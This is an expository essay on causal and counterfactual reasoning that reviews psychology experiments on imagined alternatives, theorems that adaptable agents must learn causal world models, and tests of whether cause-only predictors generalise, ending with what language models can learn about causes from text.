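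These results seem to count against the first claim. Byrne replies that people consider the same possibilities in both cases but choose from them differently. For a causal explanation they look for something strongly associated with the outcome, and for a counterfactual one, something easy to change. Other evidence supports a link between causal and counterfactual thinking. People judged more strongly that a painkiller's side effects had made a runner lose her race if she could have taken a painkiller without side effects than if the alternative had the same ones. Byrne's reply would be hard to refute if researchers could use it to explain any mismatch after the fact. The clips of colliding balls avoid this difficulty because each question specifies which ball to remove.

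The first claim is therefore well supported for simple physical events, but we can learn little from it about general knowledge. The correlation of .96 is between one group's causal judgments and another group's counterfactual judgments, and it would be just as high however the second group worked out where B would have gone. They could have extended B's line of motion using the statistical rule that moving balls usually keep going straight.

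### Imagining that an effect had not happened

Tests of the second claim often measure whether people backtrack, that is, infer from an imagined change that its causes were different too. A system can backtrack without knowing which variables cause which, so the useful evidence is whether people backtrack when an effect simply fails to occur but not when something external prevents it.

The psychologist Lance Rips tested backtracking in 2010 with descriptions of machines. People learned, for example, that components A and B cause component C to operate, and then judged whether A would be operating if C were not. They often inferred that A would have been off, even though an intervention on C would not change A. Rips explained this with a theory by the philosopher Eric Hiddleston, in which people imagine the smallest change that breaks no causal law. If A always makes C operate, C can be off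 only if A is off too, but if A only usually does, A could still be on.

Edwards and Rips (2012), in *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, asked 32 students about eight machines with four components each. Component A drove B and C, which in turn drove D. Some links always worked and others only usually did. When a link always worked, the students avoided imagining that it had failed and instead imagined that the earlier component had been off. When a link only usually worked, they were more willing to imagine that the earlier component had been on and the link had failed.

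The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Half of the students imagined that a component "had not operated", and the other half that it "had failed". The researchers scored each answer +1 if the student said that another component would have operated, −1 if the student said it would not have, and 0 for "might or might not". On the questions where an intervention and Hiddleston's theory give different answers, the average was −0.27 for "had not operated" and 0.17 for "had failed". In their explanations, students who read "had not operated" reasoned back from the component to its causes 65 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for "had failed". A component that has failed is probably broken, so the fact that it did not operate is no longer evidence about the components before it. People can also change how they interpret a supposition within the same story. Gerstenberg,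 Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Back on track*, found that people's answers about whether Dan would have died if Bob had not shot depended on whether they were also asked what would have caused Bob not to shoot.

These results fit the second claim well. A record of which components tend to be on together would be the same whether a component is off because its cause is off or because it has broken, so people who reasoned only from that record would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

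### How much of the actual case people keep

Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, combine both readings in one model. Where Pearl's procedure carries every background factor over from the actual case, their model lets each one change. With probability *s*, called stability, a background factor keeps its actual value. Otherwise the model draws a new value from that factor's ordinary distribution:

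P(imagined value) = *s* × (1 if it matches the actual value, 0 if not) + (1 − *s*) × P(that value in general)

If *s* is 1, the imagined scenario keeps the whole actual background. If *s* is 0, it ignores the actual case altogether.

In their example, a cook makes bacon on 90 percent of days, and the smoke sets off the alarm on 90 percent of those days, depending on the air currents. Nothing else sets it off. Today the cook made bacon and the alarm sounded. If the alarm had been silent, would the cook still have made bacon?

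With *s* at 0.5, the probability of bacon on the imagined day is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, before taking the silent alarm into account. The probability that the air currents would carry the smoke to the alarm is also 0.95. If somebody had disabled the alarm, its silence would not be evidence about breakfast, so the probability of bacon would stay at 0.95. If the alarm had stayed silent without being disabled, either the bacon or the right air currents must have been missing. The probability of silence is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, and the probability of both silence and bacon is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The probability of bacon given the silence is therefore 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.49.

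Lucas and Kemp tested the model in six experiments about hormones in mice. In the second, hormone A sometimes caused B, B sometimes caused C, and one mouse had all three. Lucas and Kemp asked people to suppose either that a researcher had observed B to be absent or that a food had prevented B from forming. People were more likely to say that the mouse would still have had A when the food had prevented B than when the researcher had observed its absence (p < .001). They therefore distinguished observing from intervening in imagined cases, as they do in ordinary predictions.

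The first experiment measured how far people keep facts that are unrelated to the change. The mouse had two rare hormones, A and B, which did not influence each other. A second group answered similar questions without being told which hormones the mouse actually had. The table shows people's average estimate of the probability that the mouse would have B.

| Supposition about A | People told that the mouse has both | People told nothing about the actual mouse |
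|---|---|---|
| A is observed to be absent | .53 | .41 |
| A is prevented by the food | .72 | .46 |

People who knew that the mouse had B were more likely to keep B in the imagined case, but they were far from certain. Pearl's procedure gives a probability of 1, because removing A leaves B's background unchanged. Starting afresh gives 0.1, because the participants took "a very small number" of mice to mean about 10 in 100. The right-hand column should therefore be close to 0.1, but it isn't. Lucas and Kemp calculated these probabilities from yes-or-no answers and confidence ratings, counting an unconfident answer as 0.5. Doubt and guesswork therefore pulled every figure towards 0.5, which makes the difference between the columns better evidence than the figures themselves.

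The third experiment is close to the story of Bob, who did the opposite of whatever Ann did when he was angry with her. In most mice, hormone C was present if hormone A was present and absent if A was absent. In a few mice this was reversed. People read about a mouse that had A but not C, which meant it was one of the few, and judged how likely it was that the mouse would have had C if it had not had A. Someone who assumes the hidden reason for the reversal would still apply should think C likely, while someone who follows the general pattern should think it unlikely. The average probability people gave was .59, and .67 when the story named a hormone that caused the reversal. The lack of a comparison group weakens this result. So does the fact that people who were told about the reversing hormone gave a probability below .5 that it would still have been present, even though C's presence depended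 on it.

The fourth experiment tested whether people change as little as possible when they imagine a scenario. Either of two hormones, A or B, was enough to produce C, and almost all mice had both, but one mouse had none of the three. If that mouse had had C, the smallest change would be to add only one of A or B. But people thought that A and B would each probably have been present. They seem to have imagined a more typical mouse, not just the one most similar to the actual mouse, which is a problem for any theory that considers only the most similar possible worlds.

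Across all six experiments, the predictions of Lucas and Kemp's model had a correlation of .95 with people's average answers when *s* was .53. The correlation was .21 for Pearl's procedure, .66 for a model that ignored the actual case and .70 for Rips's version of Hiddleston's theory. Pearl's procedure did badly partly because it never backtracks and makes no allowance for guessing. Adding that allowance helped, but its errors were still more than twice as large as the new model's. On the data from Rips's own four experiments, the correlation was .86 for the new model and .85 for his. Lucas and Kemp excluded everyone who missed any of nine check questions, which left 64 of the 111 people recruited for the counterfactual questions, so the close fit describes people who followed the instructions carefully.

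A newer test gave weaker support to all the models. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students a system in which hormone A usually causes B, and B and C each usually cause D. Each student then made 56 judgments, enough to fit the models to individuals. Lucas and Kemp's model was best for about 40 percent of the students. A new model was best for another 29 percent. It assumes that people start from the actual background and change it in random steps, so the longer they continue, the less of the actual case remains. The two models made very similar predictions.

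About a fifth of the students hardly distinguished counterfactual questions from ordinary ones, answering as if they knew the causal system but nothing about the particular mouse. For the typical student, stability was only about .26, roughly half the value that fitted Lucas and Kemp's data. The average correlation between a student's answers and the model's was .68, compared with .57 for a model that ignored the actual case. People's imagined scenarios thus rely heavily on general causal knowledge, while their use of the facts of the case varies a great deal. Many people seem to carry out only part of the abduction step in the three-step procedure.

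In all these experiments, the researchers told people the causal structure. The results show that people use causal knowledge to imagine a scenario when they are given that knowledge, but not how often they do this in everyday life.

### Pretend play

Young children offer a more natural example, because they imagine things without being asked to. In 2012, Daphna Buchsbaum and colleagues tested whether children keep causal rules when they pretend, or whether pretending is free association, in which anything could happen next. They taught three- and four-year-olds a new rule, that certain blocks made a machine play "Happy Birthday" and others did not. Then they took the machine away and encouraged the children to pretend that an ordinary box was the machine, to see whether the children would still act on the rule.

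As summarised in *A plausible role of imagination in pretend play, counterfactual reasoning, and executive functions*, the children answered counterfactual questions better in the pretend condition. Their answers in the game also correlated with their answers to the counterfactual questions, even after the researchers controlled for age. A later study with children from low-income families in Peru and the United States found a similar advantage for pretending.

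The children had only just learned the rule, so they could not have copied the game from past experience with such machines. This suggests that they built the imagined scene from a general rule. It is less clear whether the rule was causal, since a child who had learned only that some blocks go with music could pretend in the same way. The correlation between the two tasks does not show that the rule was causal either, because a third ability, such as understanding the question, might help with both.

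It is also doubtful whether children of this age reason about counterfactuals in the strict sense. A child can use the general rule to work out what a different block would do, without considering what actually happened. Gerstenberg points out that researchers once credited two-year-olds with counterfactual reasoning, but later work found that the children could have reached the right answers in other ways. In a harder test, children must say whether an outcome with two causes, each sufficient by itself, would still have happened without one of them. They get this right at about six or seven. Before then, they may use general knowledge to imagine what would happen but have trouble combining it with the facts of a particular case.

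### When people lose general knowledge

If imagining scenarios depends on general knowledge, people who lose that knowledge should find it difficult to imagine scenarios. Researchers can test this by studying patients with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease. These patients gradually lose general knowledge, such as the meanings of words and the uses of objects, but remember recent events relatively well.

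In 2012, Muireann Irish and colleagues compared patients with semantic dementia, patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people. The patients with semantic dementia recalled recent events about as well as the healthy group, but were much worse at imagining events in their own future. The Alzheimer's patients had difficulty with both. Language problems alone do not explain the difference, because describing a memory also takes words. People seem to need more than memories of particular events to imagine a new scene. Van Hoeck, Watson and Barbey (2015) give a compatible account in *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, where they describe counterfactual thought as drawing on both general knowledge and specific memories.

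This is strong evidence that imagination needs general knowledge, but it does not show what kind. Someone who no longer knows what a restaurant is cannot imagine lunch at Chez Pierre, whether the lost knowledge consisted of statistical rules about menus and waiters or causal rules about ordering and being served. The disease does not selectively remove either kind. A more informative study would look for patients who could still imagine a scene with its usual objects but no longer knew what would happen if one of them were changed.

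### Mental models without causal equations

Some psychologists accept that people imagine alternatives but doubt that they use causal models to do it. Byrne and Philip Johnson-Laird argue that people represent a small number of possibilities. People who hear "If Abi pressed the button the machine stopped" at first think of just one possibility, in which she pressed it and the machine stopped. People who hear "If Abi had pressed the button the machine would have stopped" think of two from the outset. They imagine that she pressed it and the machine stopped, but they also represent the facts, in which she didn't press it and the machine didn't stop, and they keep track of which possibility is imagined and which is factual.

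Eye movements in an experiment that Byrne describes support this. People heard that if there had been roses in a shop, there would have been lilies. As they listened, they looked at a picture of roses and lilies and then, within a few hundred milliseconds of hearing the rest of the sentence, at the same picture crossed out. When they heard "if there are roses then there are lilies", they looked mainly at the first picture. The theory also predicts which conclusions people will draw. When told that the machine did not stop, people infer much more often from the counterfactual sentence than from the factual one that Abi did not press the button. Byrne argues that this is harder to explain if people calculate conditional probabilities or intervene on causal models.

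The difficulty seems smaller than Byrne suggests. The wording "had pressed" hints that Abi did not press the button, and a person with a causal model can pick up that hint as easily as anyone else. Once they know the machine is running, they can also infer that she did not press the button by reasoning from the observed effect to its cause, which requires no intervention.

A list of possibilities also leaves out people's knowledge of what causes what. "Pressed and stopped" and "not pressed and not stopped" are the right two possibilities if the button stops the machine, but also if the machine pulls the button in when it stops, or if a power cut both stops the machine and pulls the button in. People couldn't tell from the list alone what would happen to the button if a technician stopped the machine by hand. Byrne accepts that knowledge shapes which possibilities people consider. For example,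 people who learn that Bill is in Brazil if he is in Rio, and that he is not in Brazil, readily conclude that he is not in Rio, because they know where Rio is. For the button, the knowledge that would shape the possibilities is causal. The theory of mental models therefore describes what people have in mind once they understand a sentence, and it can be combined with causal general knowledge.

In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the simulation heuristic, by which people judge how probable or how close an alternative was from how easily they can imagine it. Later research found that people make strikingly similar choices about what to change. They turn unusual actions into usual ones, as with the man's route home, and change things under someone's control more often than things that are not. The theory explains which alternative comes to mind, whereas a causal model predicts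 what would follow from it. Byrne reports a pattern that suggests causal knowledge also affects what people choose to change. They tend to change the first event in a causal sequence, but the most recent event in a series of events that do not cause one another.

### Errors that a simulation should not make

The strongest doubts concern mental simulation itself. Many researchers compare it to a game engine, the software that calculates the movement of objects in a video game step by step. Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, describes this as one of two leading approaches. The other is that people use perceptual features and rules of thumb. Ullman says there is no strong consensus yet. To judge whether a tower of blocks is unstable, a person could imagine it falling or assume that tall towers fall. The rule of thumb is faster but would be wrong about a tall tower whose blocks were glued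 together.

Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, argue that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physical things. Suppose somebody puts several objects in a box, closes the lid and shakes it hard. A simulation would have to follow every collision, which gets harder with each object added, but anyone can see at once that the objects will still be in the box. Similarly, people know that an eel in a closed tank will stay there, even if they don't know how eels swim and so could not simulate it. Part of the argument, though not these examples, depends on the limits of physics software at the time, which are a poor guide to what a brain can do.

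In one experiment that directly supports their point, people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A simulation with some noise matched the participants' predictions in most cases. But when obstacles meant the ball could reach only one target, people reached the answer much earlier than the simulation did.

This objection applies more to simulation than to causal knowledge. The rule "an object in a closed container stays in the container" describes no motion, but it is causal because it implies what would happen if someone closed the lid and suggests what could happen if someone opened it. People can therefore use causal knowledge to imagine the outcome of shaking the box without simulating it step by step.

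Davis and Marcus also list systematic mistakes that people make. When people draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, their drawings are often not even roughly right. They do much better when they place a bucket to catch the weight. They also make basic errors about balance beams but predict fairly well which way a tower of blocks will fall, even though the same laws govern both. Small errors of perception could make a correct simulation less precise, but they could not make people consistently wrong about balance beams and right about towers.

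Some mistakes come from using a false causal theory. When a ball leaves a spiral tube, many people expect it to keep curving. An influential explanation is that they believe moving things carry an inner "impetus", an idea physicists gave up long ago. On this account, people use a causal rule to imagine the ball's path, but the rule is wrong. Ullman notes that many of these mistakes largely disappear when people see realistic moving scenes instead of sketches. Visualising the movement can help too. In an experiment that Davis and Marcus describe, people considered a narrow glass and a wide one, equally tall and filled to the same level, and judged which would have to tilt further before it poured. The narrow one would, but 19 of the 20 people who answered without imagining the movement got it wrong. People who imagined tilting the glasses did much better.

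In 2020, Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found an error that is harder to reconcile with simulation. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely certain events were to follow. People consistently rated it more likely that two events would both happen than that one of them would. That is impossible, because whenever both happen, each of them happens. If people ran a simulation many times and counted the results, they would never count more runs with both events than runs with one of them, even if the simulation were noisy.

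In reply, Ilona Bass and colleagues proposed in a paper that appeared online in 2022 that people simulate only part of a scene. Their model of partial simulation closely matched people's errors in scenes like those of Ludwin-Peery and colleagues. The question affects which objects people include. Someone asked whether a vase will fall might leave a rolling ball out of the simulation, but would include it if asked whether the ball will hit the table and the vase will fall. The second simulation contains a cause that the first one lacked. A partial simulation saves effort in the way Wong and colleagues describe, but it leads to errors when it leaves out something that matters.

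People seem to have trouble simulating a whole scene at once. In 2025, Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman asked people to continue the motion of objects in their imagination after an animation stopped. People could move only about one object at a time, far fewer than they can follow with their eyes. A person imagining two falling objects apparently moves first one and then the other. Mary Hegarty reached a similar conclusion about pulleys in 1992 by recording where people looked in a diagram. People started with one part, worked out what it would do to the next, and followed the chain of causes to the end.

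## Whether a system that adapts must know causes

People imagine a set of pulleys moving by following a chain of causes, but a machine might do this another way. The hardest test for such a machine is a distribution shift, a change between the conditions a system learned in and those it is used in. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that any agent that copes well enough with a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, regardless of the agent's design or training.

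A well-known predecessor of this idea is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that some optimal controller responds in a fixed way to each state, and the response could be the same for every state. People often cite the theorem as proof of a much stronger claim, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.

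### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

The theorem of Richens and Everitt concerns an agent that makes a single decision, perhaps after observing part of its environment. The result has a utility, a number for how good it is. The agent's regret is the amount of expected utility it loses by not following the best policy:

regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

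Suppose a program decides each morning whether to close a harbour. An open harbour has a utility of 1 on a calm day and 0 in a storm, and a closed one has a utility of 0.5 in any weather. The program should therefore close the harbour if the probability of a storm is above 0.5. When pressure is low, that probability is 0.8, so leaving the harbour open has an expected utility of 0.2. The regret is 0.3, the difference between this and the utility of closing it.

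Richens and Everitt represent shifts as interventions on the environment. An intervention might set a variable to a fixed value, or add a constant to the value it would otherwise have had. They also allow mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. The agent must have low regret under every such mixture, including when it can no longer see some of its usual inputs.

Two further assumptions are that the agent's decision does not affect anything in the environment that matters for the utility, and that the best decision depends on how likely each state of the environment is. The harbour program meets both, because closing a harbour does not change the weather and neither choice is best in all weather.

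The proof shows how an observer who knows the variables and the utilities could work out the causal model just by watching the agent's decisions. Say the observer wants to know the probability *p* of a storm when something forces the pressure down. They consider a mixture that forces the pressure down with probability *q* and otherwise prevents a storm. Leaving the harbour open is then worth 1 − *qp* on average and closing it is worth 0.5, so the best choice switches when *qp* = 0.5. If the program switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. Other mixtures reveal other parts of the barometer model:

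| With probability *q* | Otherwise | Best choice switches at *q* = | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the pressure down | Prevent a storm | 0.625 | Storm at low pressure: 0.8 |
| Force the pressure to normal | Force a storm | 0.556 | Storm at normal pressure: 0.1 |
| Leave the weather alone | Force a storm | 0.725 | Storm overall: 0.31 |
| Force low pressure and a storm | Force the needle down and prevent a storm | 0.526 | Needle falls at low pressure: 0.9 |

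The first two rows show that pressure influences storms. Together with the third, they show how often pressure is low, because 0.31 is the weighted average of 0.8 and 0.1 only if pressure is low on 30 percent of days. The last row concerns the choice on days when the program can see that the barometer's needle has fallen. If the observer holds the pressure fixed and moves the needle, the probability of a storm stays the same, so the barometer is not a direct cause of storms.

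In larger systems, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back through their causes. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent trying to keep the utility high whatever disturbs the world has to account for how the utility depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on.

For an agent with no regret, the method recovers the exact graph and probabilities for everything upstream of the utility. It works in almost all environments, where "almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is an environment in which a variable changes how much the outcome varies but not its average, since no decision would depend on that variable.

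Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the harbour program had regret of up to 0.05, it might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.5625 and *q* = 0.6875, and the observer could conclude only that *p* lies between 0.73 and 0.89. When regret is small, the largest possible error in the observer's estimate grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links are the first to become undetectable, because the observer cannot tell their effects from the agent's mistakes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to keep its regret low under these shifts.

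The researchers tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which could influence the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. The task was to infer the direction of influence from the agent's decisions alone. When the agent's regret could be as high as 30 percent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still found the right direction in about 90 percent of the environments, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the researchers simulated the agent by calculating the best decisions from the true model and then adding errors. The test therefore shows that an observer can extract causal knowledge from imperfect decisions, but it is not evidence that trained agents have such knowledge.

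### What the theorem leaves open

The causal knowledge might exist only implicitly in the agent's policy. The harbour program could be a huge table that lists the right decision for every mixture. An observer could derive the causal model from that table, but the table would contain no separate rule for storms that a programmer could replace. The theorem therefore supports the weak thesis, that general knowledge must contain causal information in some form, but does not settle the strong thesis.

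The agent in the theorem also knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one. Any knowledge required for the easier task is therefore also required for the harder one.

That argument is sound for agents that cannot learn anything after the shift. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment, and who has to make good decisions immediately. The doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A doctor who could experiment on the new ward might learn what works by trial and error, getting the causal information there instead of needing it beforehand.

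Causal knowledge may still make such relearning faster. If a town's climate changes so that pressure is low more often, a system with separate causal rules has to update only the rule for pressure. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of the two possible causal directions between a pair of variables and finds that the correct model adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

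The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent can acquire the knowledge it needs. A program trained only on the barometer diary could not reliably make good decisions after somebody pushed the needle, unless it made the right assumptions about the causal graph. According to Richens and Everitt, adapting to new conditions involves a hidden causal discovery problem.

The most serious limitation is the range of shifts the agent must be able to handle. The proof uses interventions on every relevant variable, in all proportions, and no real harbour program will face something forcing the pressure down on exactly 62.5 percent of days. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove it.

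Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, drop the assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred. A robot might work in two buildings with identical-looking doors that open by pushing in one building and by pulling in the other. To do well in both, it has to remember something that indicates which building it is in. Yamin and colleagues prove that if two environments require an agent to pass through the same state but take different actions there, the memory of any nearly optimal agent must differ between the two environments.

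The agent needs to remember only one fact to handle the doors, so this result does not imply a causal model. A second theorem comes closer to implying one. If the agent's memory is good enough to estimate each action's value for a rich set of one-step test goals, an observer can decode the approximate effects of those actions from that memory. But this condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because an action's value for such a goal is already a prediction of what the action will lead to.

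*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could use a causal model to plan when it does not know how its environment has changed. A POMDP is a planning problem in which the agent sees only part of the current state. The proposed planner treats the change as an unknown intervention and tracks how likely each combination of state and intervention is. The paper proves that the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on.

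### New actions and new goals

Unlike the harbour program, most agents change their surroundings. A factory robot, for example, moves through the building, uses tools and transforms products. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that such agents, too, must have learned the causal model of their environment if they can adapt to distribution shifts. They also provide an algorithm for extracting that model from an agent's optimal decisions. The proof removes the most restrictive assumption about the task, but it still applies only to agents that can adapt to shifts in their environment.

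Richens and colleagues proved that agents with multi-step goals need a predictive model. Their proof keeps the environment the same and varies the agent's goals. The agent sees the whole state of the environment, can get from any state to any other, and must achieve goals made up of up to *n* sub-goals in a row. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its chance of achieving each of these goals is at least 90 percent of the best agent's.

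In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), an observer can again learn about the environment from the point at which the agent's choice switches. The agent's first action commits it to one of two bets about how often a repeated attempt will succeed. For instance, a robot might have to bet on whether a stiff door will open more than *k* times in ten attempts. If the door opens 80 percent of the time, a good agent bets that it will open more than seven times, but bets against it opening more than eight times. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the door opens roughly 80 percent of the time.

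If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the value recovered by the method of Richens and colleagues is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *P* = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for goals with ten sub-goals and 0.06 for goals with a hundred. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate models. Richens and colleagues prove that this does not apply to agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action, which can be optimal even if their policies contain no information about these probabilities.

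They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. This is better evidence about learning systems than the earlier simulation because these agents learned from experience, but the environment was tiny.

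The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, so it is partly causal. But it can leave out causal relations between things that happen at the same time. Suppose an agent steering a ship has a model that includes the air pressure and the barometer reading. To plan a route, the agent needs to know which combinations of pressure and reading will follow each change of course. It doesn't need to know whether the pressure moves the barometer's needle or the needle changes the pressure, because both rules can give the same predictions for every course. It would need to know this if somebody might tamper with the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

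Nayebi weakens the conditions of the many-goals theorem. The agent may choose its actions partly at random and needs to do well only on average over a set of test goals. If it cannot see the whole state, it must keep a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures. Nayebi also proves that the gap between experiments and counterfactuals remains. An agent could pass all these tests and still be unable to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, unless each action always has the same result in a given state.

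The original assumption about the failure rate is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent chooses based on the current state and the goal, no fixed limit on its failure rate can hold for goals of every length unless the agent is optimal. This result does not refute the many-goals theorem, which sets a maximum length, but it suggests that real agents will know some parts of their environment well and others badly. An online shopping agent might know exactly what happens when it logs in or submits an order but be wrong about pages it never needs.

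Lu and colleagues therefore test knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For a probability of 0.8, a failure rate of 0.1 and ten repetitions, their error bound is about 0.08, compared with 0.20 from the earlier formula. Their basic procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about a familiar environment but cannot discover how an unfamiliar one works.

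Together, these theorems count against the claim that an agent can adapt without causal knowledge, at least for agents that can carry out many long plans or cope with many interventions. How much causal information an agent needs depends on what it has to do. None of the theorems implies that the agent must store that information as separate rules.

### Predictors that use only causes

Many researchers infer from the link between causes and adaptation that a model should work better in new places if it uses only the causes of an outcome to predict it. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on data from some groups or places and tested them on others.

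For each task, they used existing research to sort the available features by their causal relationship to the outcome. In the diabetes task, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causes. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that might cause diabetes, or might both influence it and be influenced by it, such as obesity and diet. They counted high blood pressure and heart disease among the effects of diabetes.

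In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, on both the original population and the new one. In 7 tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between the two populations than that of models limited to causes. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

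Part of the explanation is that the causal models had few features to use. In two of the hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as definite causes. The wider set, which had 1,445 features in those tasks, is a fairer comparison. It did better than the narrow set but did not beat using all the features. Training methods designed to find stable causal relationships did not beat using all the features either, in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply them.

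They also checked whether mistakes in their sorting could explain the result, for example by trying 500 random subsets of features in each task. Almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill the question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the student's success, so these exceptions don't support the case for causal predictors either.

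The mathematical argument for causal predictors is that predicting from an outcome's direct causes gives the smallest possible worst-case error. This holds if the model has access to all the direct causes, the rule that produces the outcome stays the same, and the features can change in any way. Ordinary differences between populations are rarely as extreme as this worst case. In their simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best predictions only when the shift was strong.

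The barometer shows why. Suppose nobody has recorded the air pressure, so a model restricted to recorded causes of storms has nothing to use and always predicts calm weather. Another model predicts a storm whenever the barometer falls. Their accuracies would be:

| Conditions | Barometer model | Causes only |
|---|---|---|
| The original town | 80% | 69% |
| A town where pressure is low on 60 percent of days | 77% | 48% |
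| The original town, with somebody setting the needle by coin toss | 50% | 69% |

The barometer carries information about a cause of storms that is missing from the data, even though it does not cause storms itself. That information is still useful in the second town because barometers work the same way there, and it becomes useless only when somebody interferes with the needle.

Effects of the outcome can help predict it even when all its causes are known. Wet streets are evidence of a storm whatever the air pressure was, and high blood pressure is some evidence of diabetes. In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding them to the causes improved accuracy on the new population. On the original population, using the effects alone was no better than always predicting the same outcome, and in two tasks it did extremely badly on the new population.

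These results are compatible with the theorem of Richens and Everitt, which applies to agents that do well under deliberate interventions on every relevant variable, including the needle. The populations that Nastl and Hardt compared did not differ in that way. The theorem also concerns whether an agent knows the causes, and an agent that knows them need not predict from them alone. A model restricted to causes leaves out evidence such as the barometer reading, but an agent with the full causal model would use the reading on ordinary days and ignore it if the agent knew that somebody had moved the needle.

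The results do count against a general preference for causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods must now find real datasets on which these methods do better. They suggest two possible cases: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical record system. They also question whether causal rules are as stable as the theory assumes. Smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee, for example, but had much less effect in California. A defender of causal models could reply that the rule for class size must include other factors, such as the supply of good teachers. This may be true, but a model can use such a rule only if somebody has measured those factors.

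In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of models that use every feature to hidden common causes of the features and the outcome, which vary from one population to another. When a hidden cause changes, the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome can change too, so a method that looks for a stable relationship may not find one. Features that are not causes can then help by carrying information about the hidden cause, as the barometer does about pressure.

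In one of their simulations, an outcome rose with a feature within every population, but a model trained on the combined data learned that the outcome fell as the feature rose. Three methods designed for distribution shifts made similar mistakes. The model recovered the correct direction when the researchers added summary statistics for each population, such as the feature's average. Its predictions for new populations improved further when they added a feature related to the hidden factor. This explanation uses causal structure to account for the success of predictors that ignore it, so their success gives little support to the denial. It does show that a system can benefit from causal structure without representing it, as long as the system has informative features and nobody interferes with them.

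Causal structure seems most useful when information is missing or the environment itself changes. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares world models with and without the correct causal graph, trained on matched data. When the models could observe everything, the graph made no difference to their errors under new conditions. The graph limited the errors when the models could observe only part of the environment, and helped when the layout changed.

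## What models trained to predict learn about causes

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, and a video model by predicting the next frames of a clip. Neither intervenes in the world during this training, as someone would by pushing a barometer needle. Much of their training data nevertheless differs from the barometer diary. If all of it were like the diary, the causal hierarchy theorem would apply to these models, and neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind would help.

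### Interventions in the training data

A language model can learn passively from data about interventions, because text on the internet includes laboratory reports, repair manuals and people's accounts of what they tried and what happened next. "I pushed the barometer needle down and the weather stayed fine" reports an intervention, and "it would have rained anyway" states a counterfactual. The learning is passive because the model does not choose the actions it learns from, but data are observational only if nobody set the variables from outside. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational when somebody reads the paper instead of doing the experiment.

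This weakens Pearl's argument that a system trained on data stays at the level of association if it makes "no reference to the world outside the data". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations in a text could supply that reference. A sentence such as "both readings fell because the pressure dropped" gives part of the causal graph, which no table of frequencies contains. Text is still an imperfect source, because it includes false causal claims and because people who write that they took a drug and recovered were not randomly assigned to take it.

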